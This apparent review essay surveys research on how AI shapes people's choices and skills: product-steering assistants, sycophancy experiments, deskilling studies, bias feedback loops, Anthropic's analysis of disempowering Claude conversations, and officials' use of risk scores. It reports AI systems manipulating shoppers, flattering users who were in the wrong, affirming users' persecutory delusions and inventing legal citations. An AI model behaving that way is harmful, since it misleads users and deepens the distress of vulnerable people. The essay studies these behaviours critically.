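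Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective at steering people toward the wrong product. A company might therefore be able to build a harmful adviser just by instructing it to favour that product, without any expertise in manipulation. More than three-quarters of participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful. However, nobody was spending real money, and people may think harder when they are.

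### Writing suggestions and predictions

A writing assistant can influence its user without offering any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The effect on the posts is unsurprising because the assistant supplied some of the words, but the survey result suggests that people can come to hold an opinion partly by writing it down.

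An AI may even influence people by supposedly predicting what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports three experiments besides the repeated game described earlier. In two of them, people played the game only once. Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 only if an AI had predicted that the player would take Box B alone. The contents were already fixed when the player chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

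In the larger experiment, 42% to 45% of players gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. The players had received no advice from an AI, and the researchers had used no real prediction system. Some philosophers defend taking one box when the predictor is very reliable, so these players were not necessarily irrational. But nobody had given them evidence that this predictor was reliable.

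The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third experiment, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Unlike a persuasive AI, a sycophantic one has no position of its own to argue for, but it can still change what people do by making them more confident in what they already thought. The Decoder gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention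 to clean up "commendable".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 disputes that people had described on a Reddit forum. In every case, the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models were all available by the summer of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

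The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation. Some talked to a model that treated their behaviour as justified, and the rest to one that treated it as unjustified.

| Difference after flattering advice, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
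|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The score for willingness to make amends combined answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. In the real conflicts, the score was 10% lower among people who had talked to the flattering model.

Neither experiment had a neutral adviser, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. If a neutral adviser would have left people halfway between the two groups, flattery lowered willingness to make amends by only about a quarter of a point in the real conflicts. The critical model may also have been unfair to some users, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. The experiment on real conflicts does show that the AI's verdict affected how people judged their own conduct, even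 though they had far more information about the conflict than the AI did.

The study also recorded only whether participants intended to apologise, not whether they did. The petition experiments give some reason for caution, since effects on what people think may not match effects on what they do. However, an intention to apologise is closer to action than a policy opinion is.

Participants rated the flattering model's answers as 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. That gives companies a reason to keep the flattery, especially if they train their models on users' ratings. Participants also described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as the critical one. Someone who wants an outside opinion may therefore think they got one when the AI only repeated their own side of the story.

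### How far the results carry

Nearly all of these participants were paid. The political conversations with human and AI persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign invited a million voters to do so, 1% accepted, and one in 25 of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain 400 votes. An advert that reached 500,000 people would gain 1,000 votes even if it changed only one vote in 500, a twentieth of the chatbot's rate. That assumed effect of 0.2 percentage points is consistent with Vargiu and Nai's estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

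The effects also fade. About a third of the American effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British experiments. In the comparison with human persuaders, when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because some effect lasted that long, people probably hadn't just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that wanted to keep the full 12.9 points would have to talk to people again, and nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

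The fading of persuasive effects matters less when people act immediately. A petition signature remains after the signer loses interest, and a tenant who signs a lease on a chatbot's advice owes a year's rent even if the argument seems weak a week later. In the charity experiment, the AI raised more money on the day, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on whether people gave again.

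In an election, people also hear from the other side. Neither Lin and colleagues' experiments nor those with the debaters tested whether opposing messages cancel out. The messages would not cancel out if one party had a better system, or if one company supplied both parties and decided which positions its models would argue for.

Shopping assistants and personal advisers face fewer of these obstacles. Their users start the conversation, often when they are about to make a decision, and usually no other adviser takes part. The experiments on sponsored books and personal conflicts therefore resemble ordinary use more closely than the political ones do, although they involved cheap books and stated intentions. An assistant that steers someone's choice of pension could do far more damage, but its user would also have more reason to ask somebody else.

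## Studies of people after the AI is taken away

An AI's output may keep affecting people after they lose access to the AI. To test this, researchers let one group work with an AI, take it away, and compare the group with people who never had it. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a reliable difference between them must come from having used the AI. The group that had the AI may do better or worse, because people can learn from an AI but can also lose practice. Such lasting effects matter to the claim that AI acts mainly through people, because a count of AI answers doesn't include what people later do differently without the AI.

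### Ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three such experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 in two of the experiments and answered reading comprehension questions in the other. The AI group had a GPT-5 chatbot beside each problem. The chatbot already had the solution, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the researchers removed the chatbot. Both groups then worked alone on the same three problems and could skip any of them without losing pay.

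| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, Experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, Experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, Experiment 3 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The effect size is the difference in solved problems divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

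Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In Experiment 2, the researchers screened everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the effect was less than half as large. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people give up more easily therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, which compared 85 people with 83.

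### Less practice or less persistence

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After people get answers in seconds, unaided work may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do, so they may underestimate themselves. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them against simpler explanations.

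The simplest explanation is that the control group had more practice. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of an earlier one. People in the control group had already worked it out or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, while someone who had copied the chatbot's answer had done neither. Having less practice could also explain some of the skipping, since people tend to skip problems they don't know how to solve.

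Another possibility is that people resent losing a useful tool. To account for this, the researchers gave the control group in Experiment 2 a help panel and then removed it. But the panel contained only three worked examples that everyone had already seen, so people lost little when it was removed. The instructions also urged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time, so some people in the AI group may not have had a pen ready when the chatbot was removed.

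Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, because the control group had done more of the work. Boredom is harder to rule out, since people who had spent ten minutes copying answers might have stopped caring about a task that paid the same whatever they did.

A study could separate some of these explanations by adding a group that read worked solutions, or waited, while the AI group used the chatbot. If the added group then did as badly as the AI group, the chatbot had harmed people only by taking away practice. If it did better, using the chatbot was harmful in some other way. Liu and colleagues conclude that, at a minimum, AI took the place of practice.

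In Experiment 2, people who had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they hadn't used it. The people who didn't use the chatbot had received no more help than the control group but still beat it by 12 points, so they must have been more able or more motivated in ways that the pretest missed. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, so their lower score doesn't show that asking for answers harmed them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* has the same limitation, because participants in its study of logic puzzles chose whether to request AI help. Those who had requested it later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

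### Longer studies and opposite results

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several longer studies. In one, by Barcaui, 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. It raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam.

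Other studies found no harm, or a benefit. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 without it. Once the AI was gone, the two groups played about equally well, though those who had used it rated their own success higher. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports modest gains among less-educated participants after they lost the AI, but the follow-up questions were about the task they had just done with its help.

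The mixed results make sense if the effect depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves. The comparison between the two tutors supports this explanation because the researchers assigned the tutors at random, but it doesn't quite prove it, since a student can read hints passively or work carefully through a full solution. Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across populations, because companies that record millions of conversations don't test what their users can do alone.

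One learning platform did have such tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that in the years after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve. According to Fan, performance fell on supervised tests of what students remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. The study did not assign students to use AI and could not identify who did, but cheating with AI would explain why only the unsupervised results improved.

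### Keeping the AI's mistakes

People may also learn something false from an AI and keep applying it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants also saw an AI's verdict, which was right on most samples but always wrong on those with 40% dark cells, labelling them positive when they were negative.

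Experiment 2 had 199 participants. One group judged 60 samples with the AI and then 25 alone, while the other group worked alone throughout. In Experiment 3, all 197 participants worked both with and without the AI, in different orders. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
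| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was gone. Noticing its errors was not enough to prevent this, since 58% of the AI group in Experiment 2 said they had detected some. Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's bad advice either, as the last row shows, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. They later tested whether warnings help, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

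The researchers suggest that people may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI, or that they may have learned a new rule from it. The second explanation fits better. If people were gradually regaining concentration, their errors should have fallen during the unaided phase, but in Experiment 3 they did not fall significantly between the first and second halves. People also applied the AI's error to samples they had never seen, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, those who had used the AI called 58% of these samples positive, compared with 43% in the other group.

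It may have been reasonable for participants to learn the new rule. The disease was fictitious, and an AI that was right about everything else consistently treated 40% dark cells as a sign of it, so they could have wondered whether the instructions were oversimplified. A doctor with years of training would have more reason to trust the original rule. Participants did the unaided phase right after the aided one, although the paper describes the influence as long-term.

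### How a small bias can grow

An AI often learns its mistakes from people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tracked a bias as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time.

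The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad. The bias grew because the answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. When a network can't predict an answer from the faces, its best guess is the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it chose "sad" every time, which was the best available strategy because it would match 53% of such labels. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

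Fifty new participants then judged faces alongside the biased network. They gave their own answer to each group of faces before seeing the network's, so they could not copy it. Before working with the network, they had chosen "sad" 50% of the time. With it, they averaged 56%, rising to 61% in the last block of trials. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no significant change.

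The network influenced people partly because its answers were more biased than other people's, and partly because people gave more weight to answers labelled as AI. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, they still became more biased, but by a smaller amount, choosing "sad" 55% of the time by the last block.

The AI was still available throughout this part of the study, so the results show that people's own judgments changed but not how long the change would last. Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment that tested people after they had seen AI output. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after looking at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the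 pictures and 38% of the time afterward. There was no such increase among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

Working with an accurate AI instead improved people's own judgments. When they estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, the average error in their first answers fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased AI changed people's judgments by a similar amount relative to where they had started, but they thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

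The researchers call this process a feedback loop, though they did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on how much those people correct themselves and whether developers have accurate labels to train on. Vicente and Matute point out that in medicine, the training data often consist of past human decisions. A hospital that trained its next system on diagnoses made with the current one could pass on the current system's mistakes as if they were independent human judgments.

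### Endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors treating real patients lost skill after using AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

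Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they got it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI's marks to guide them, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. But other changes between the two periods could also have contributed to the fall in adenoma detection. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination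 took. The later patients might also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt about whether lost skill caused the decline. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Lost skill could explain this only if the AI failed to make up for it. A change in the patients would explain the lower rates both with and without the AI. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to luck.

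A randomized trial would give the AI to some doctors and not to others during the same months. The suspension would then affect both groups, so any difference between them would be much better evidence that the AI was responsible. The Polish centres randomly chose which days had AI, but this can't replace a group of doctors who never used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI only in the Polish study.

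### A newer test in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
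|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did better while using it, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

This is reassuring, though it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The study counted only larger polyps, so doctors could have started missing small ones without affecting the results.

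The Norwegian study had no group without AI either. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six.

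### From reliance to dependence

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Many people who use calculators have forgotten how to do long division, and it rarely matters, because calculators are reliable and a rough estimate will catch most typing mistakes. Similarly, a tenant loses little by forgetting how to work out rent for part of a month. Losing the ability to follow a lease is more serious, because the tenant then can't tell whether a chatbot's summary of it is right.

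Checking an AI's work on a task sometimes takes the same skill as doing the task. An endoscopist can notice a growth that the AI has missed only if they can find growths without it. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost the skill they needed to catch the AI's omissions. Participants in Vicente and Matute's study who had adopted the AI's rule would have missed its mistakes for a different reason, because they would have checked them against that same rule.

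Someone depends on an AI when they can no longer realistically do without it, or overrule it when it is wrong. This can happen without anyone noticing, as the clerk who marks lease clauses shows. He scores 64 out of 100 alone and 82 with the tool, catching 6 of its 20 errors. Suppose that after a few years he would score only 50 alone, and that with the tool he now catches 1 of the 20 errors and accepts 79 of the 80 right answers, for a score of 80. His office would see a drop of two points and might conclude that the tool had become more valuable, since it now adds 30 points to his unaided score instead of 18. If an update then made the tool worse, he would probably let most of the new errors through.

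*Investment and Self control* describes an economic model of how people get into this position. A researcher with little skill gets quicker results with AI but learns less, and can gain more overall by working without it. Having AI available can't leave people without self-control problems worse off, because they can choose not to use it when the lost learning would outweigh the quicker results, but it may leave someone tempted by quick results worse off. The claim that people with self-control can't be worse off also assumes that they foresee what they will lose. That is doubtful, because Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had changed their judgment.

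Beginners may be at greater risk than experts. The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill and could perhaps recover it with practice. A student who has always had AI may never learn it, which is what Bainbridge feared for the second generation of plant operators. None of these studies directly tested whether relying on AI makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Such a test would give people back an AI that made new mistakes and compare how many they caught with how many were caught by people who had worked without one.

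## Records from AI systems in use

Most people in the experiments worked on tasks that a researcher had chosen, often for a small payment. Records from systems in everyday use show what people do when their own relationships, jobs or court cases are at stake. But nobody set up these systems to measure reliance, so the records are always incomplete. Some have no comparison group to show what people would have done without the AI. Others don't show how often something could have gone wrong, or what happened afterwards.

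### Conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It comes in three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude's replies could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
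- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, for example by having Claude write the message that ends a relationship.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability, and looked for signs that harm had occurred.

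| | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe value judgment or action distortion potential | each between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual value judgment distortion | none found |

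The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had moderate or severe potential of some kind. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it gave the same answers.

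In the researchers' check, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. That is a loose test for something so rare, because a "severe" rating counts as agreement even when a person chose "moderate". The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and 750 of them would be mistakes if Opus wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as "severe". The first step also caused errors in the other direction by removing slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as precise.

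The rates also describe conversations rather than people. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Those could involve 76,000 people, or far fewer people who each have several. If such conversations occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one. But such conversations are probably concentrated among people who are already struggling, because disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable.

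### Potential and actual harm

Disempowerment potential can exist without harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, which creates a risk even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

Suppose the tenant asks Claude whether to sign the lease, then asks it to write to the landlord and sends the email unchanged. If the email says what the tenant wanted to say, nothing has gone wrong. If the email is hostile and the tenant cared about staying on good terms with the landlord, the tenant has acted against their own values. The conversation could be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what the tenant cares about.

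The researchers therefore looked for users who said they had acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. In about 50 cases, people had come to believe in conspiracies, such as coordinated police surveillance. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief. In about 50 other cases, people had sent messages drafted by Claude or written with its coaching to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted it at once and felt that the message had not been their own.

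These cases are good evidence that some people act on a chatbot's output on matters important to them. The evidence is weaker for a much larger pattern of people appearing to use Claude's scripts word for word. In some romantic conversations, Claude supplied ready-made messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Users accepted the wording with little or no change and came back for the next message. The researchers could see that users accepted the messages, but usually not whether they sent them.

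The true rate of harm could be higher than the recorded rate, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and someone with a false belief may not realise that anything is wrong. But the recorded cases could also overstate Claude's effect, because there is no comparison group. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. It more often agreed with what users already suspected, and users usually asked for that agreement and built on it. Someone who already thinks a neighbour is stalking them might have confronted the neighbour anyway.

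### Approval and the rise over time

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. This fits the experiments on sycophancy, in which people preferred the adviser that took their side.

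Users approved of conversations much less often when they noticed the harm. Approval rates were well below average for conversations with signs of actual action or value judgment distortion, because those signs often included regret, but still above average for those with signs of actual reality distortion. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore tend to miss the ones in which users had come to believe something false.

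The ratings don't show that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because each rating covered a whole conversation and no user was shown a more cautious answer for comparison. The researchers tested one possible consequence for training, using a *preference model*, a program that scores replies by how well people are likely to receive them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one with the highest score. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so training on these scores probably wouldn't cause much of the problem or fix it.

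In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but their release should have caused a sudden jump, and the increase continued over several months. Personal topics also became more common, but this can't be the whole explanation because the rate rose within those topics too.

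Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and most of the other 950 concern technical work. If Claude gets better at that work, fewer people may submit ratings to complain about it. If the 950 fell to 450, the worrying share would double from 5% to 10%, even though the number of worrying conversations stayed the same. A random sample of all conversations from each month would rule out this explanation, but Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to provide one.

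### Delusion and self-harm

Sharma and colleagues examined 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe signs of vulnerability. Most contained no sign of self-harm, but a notable number included passive thoughts of suicide, and far fewer included active thoughts, plans or attempts. In one group of conversations with severe reality distortion potential, Claude agreed with users, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and seldom challenged these beliefs or consistently recommended professional help.

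A single case can show that a chatbot is capable of contributing to harm. The evidence is strongest when the messages show that a person had doubts, the chatbot removed them, and the person then acted on what it wrote. A court can examine such a case in more detail than a researcher with an anonymous summary, because it can also hear from relatives and doctors. But cases reach courts and newspapers because something terrible happened, so a collection of them leaves out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, and people who had similar crises without a chatbot.

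Estimating how often AI causes such harm requires comparing how common the harm is among users and among similar people who don't use AI. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of every million chatbot users have a psychotic episode in a year, compared with 980 of every million similar non-users. The chatbot is then responsible for a net increase of 20 per million. But all 1,000 users might have chat logs full of their delusions, because people talk to chatbots about whatever is on their minds, so one can't tell from the logs alone how many of the episodes the chatbot caused, if any. The net increase of 20 could also mean that the chatbot caused 50 episodes and prevented 30.

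A randomised trial would need nearly 40 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The effect could still be important, because 20 cases in every million would be 20,000 a year among a billion users. The finding that about one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability doesn't show that Claude made anyone vulnerable. Many of these users described bereavement, illness, abuse or debt, and people in such situations may turn to a chatbot because they have few other people to talk to.

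### How officials treat automated scores

Public agencies have used automated scores since long before chatbots existed, and they often record both the recommendation and the official's decision. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas, but they are useful here because officials use them in decisions that seriously affect other people.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. The score estimates how likely the children are to enter care or be the subject of another call. When the estimated risk of entering care is high enough, the software marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the county investigated only 66% of these cases. Staff overrode about a third of the recommendations, even though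 they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

For some time, a software fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs and show workers scores that were too high or too low. This created something close to an experiment with planted errors. The county investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After those investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to disagree with the score.

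The workers could still see the correct records and hear what the caller told them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both helped, and that workers who have always had a score might do worse.

The 66% overstates the tool's influence, because workers would have investigated many of these families without it. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that a correct calculation would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The tool therefore seems to have changed the decision in about 13 of every 100 such cases. The comparison is between two periods rather than two groups, but the researchers found no other change in policy or in the kinds of calls at the time. The county investigated about 45% of cases overall in both periods, so the tool mainly changed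 which families workers investigated.

Judges in Kentucky overrode their risk-assessment tool much more often. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, but left the decision to the judge. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge granted such release to only 37% of these defendants, overruling the default for the rest. If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

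The results were similar in Virginia, where a tool recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk, non-violent offenders. The median judge followed about 40% of the recommendations, the strictest judge about 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. The share of eligible offenders who received an alternative hardly changed, falling from 34% to 33%.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one study in which judges followed pretrial recommendations 70% of the time and several others in which they often overrode them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. Staff overrode the formula much less often than those judges did, changing fewer than 4% of its classifications.

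| | Share of recommendations overridden |
|---|---|
| Polish job centres | under 4% |
| Judges in one pretrial study | 30% |
| Allegheny County, "mandatory" investigations | 34% |
| Virginia, median judge | about 60% |
| Kentucky, median judge | about 63% |

The officials' incentives explain more of this wide range than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines does. Polish staff had to give a reason when they departed from the formula but not when they followed it. In Kentucky, following the tool could be riskier for the judge than ignoring it. Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but are unlikely to notice a harmless person in jail. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them.

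People can also override a system while accepting its factual answer. A judge can agree that a defendant is low risk and still demand bail because they consider even a small risk too great. Low override rates can be misleading too. Some Polish staff entered questionnaire answers chosen to make the formula produce the group they wanted. The records would count this as following the formula, although the employee had decided the result.

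Overriding an algorithm's recommendations can make decisions better or worse. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky's judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. But Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had always followed it, and they prevented some of that harm by departing from it. In a study of 62 judges described in *Man and machine*, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

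Most of these records don't show what would have happened under the other choice. Nobody learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial if a judge jails someone the tool would have released, and nobody investigates whether a child was safe after a hotline worker closes the case. Override rates therefore show how often officials disagreed with a tool, but rarely whether they were right to disagree.

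### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since collected similar incidents from around the world. His database held 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

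Unlike the conversations with Claude, these cases hardly need a comparison group. A person who had never used AI might misread a real judgment, but would be very unlikely to cite a detailed judgment that doesn't exist. Invented cases that courts find in filings are therefore clear commission errors. The AI's output changed what the person did, and the person or their lawyer failed to check it, even though looking up a citation takes a few minutes and the penalty for a false one can be severe.

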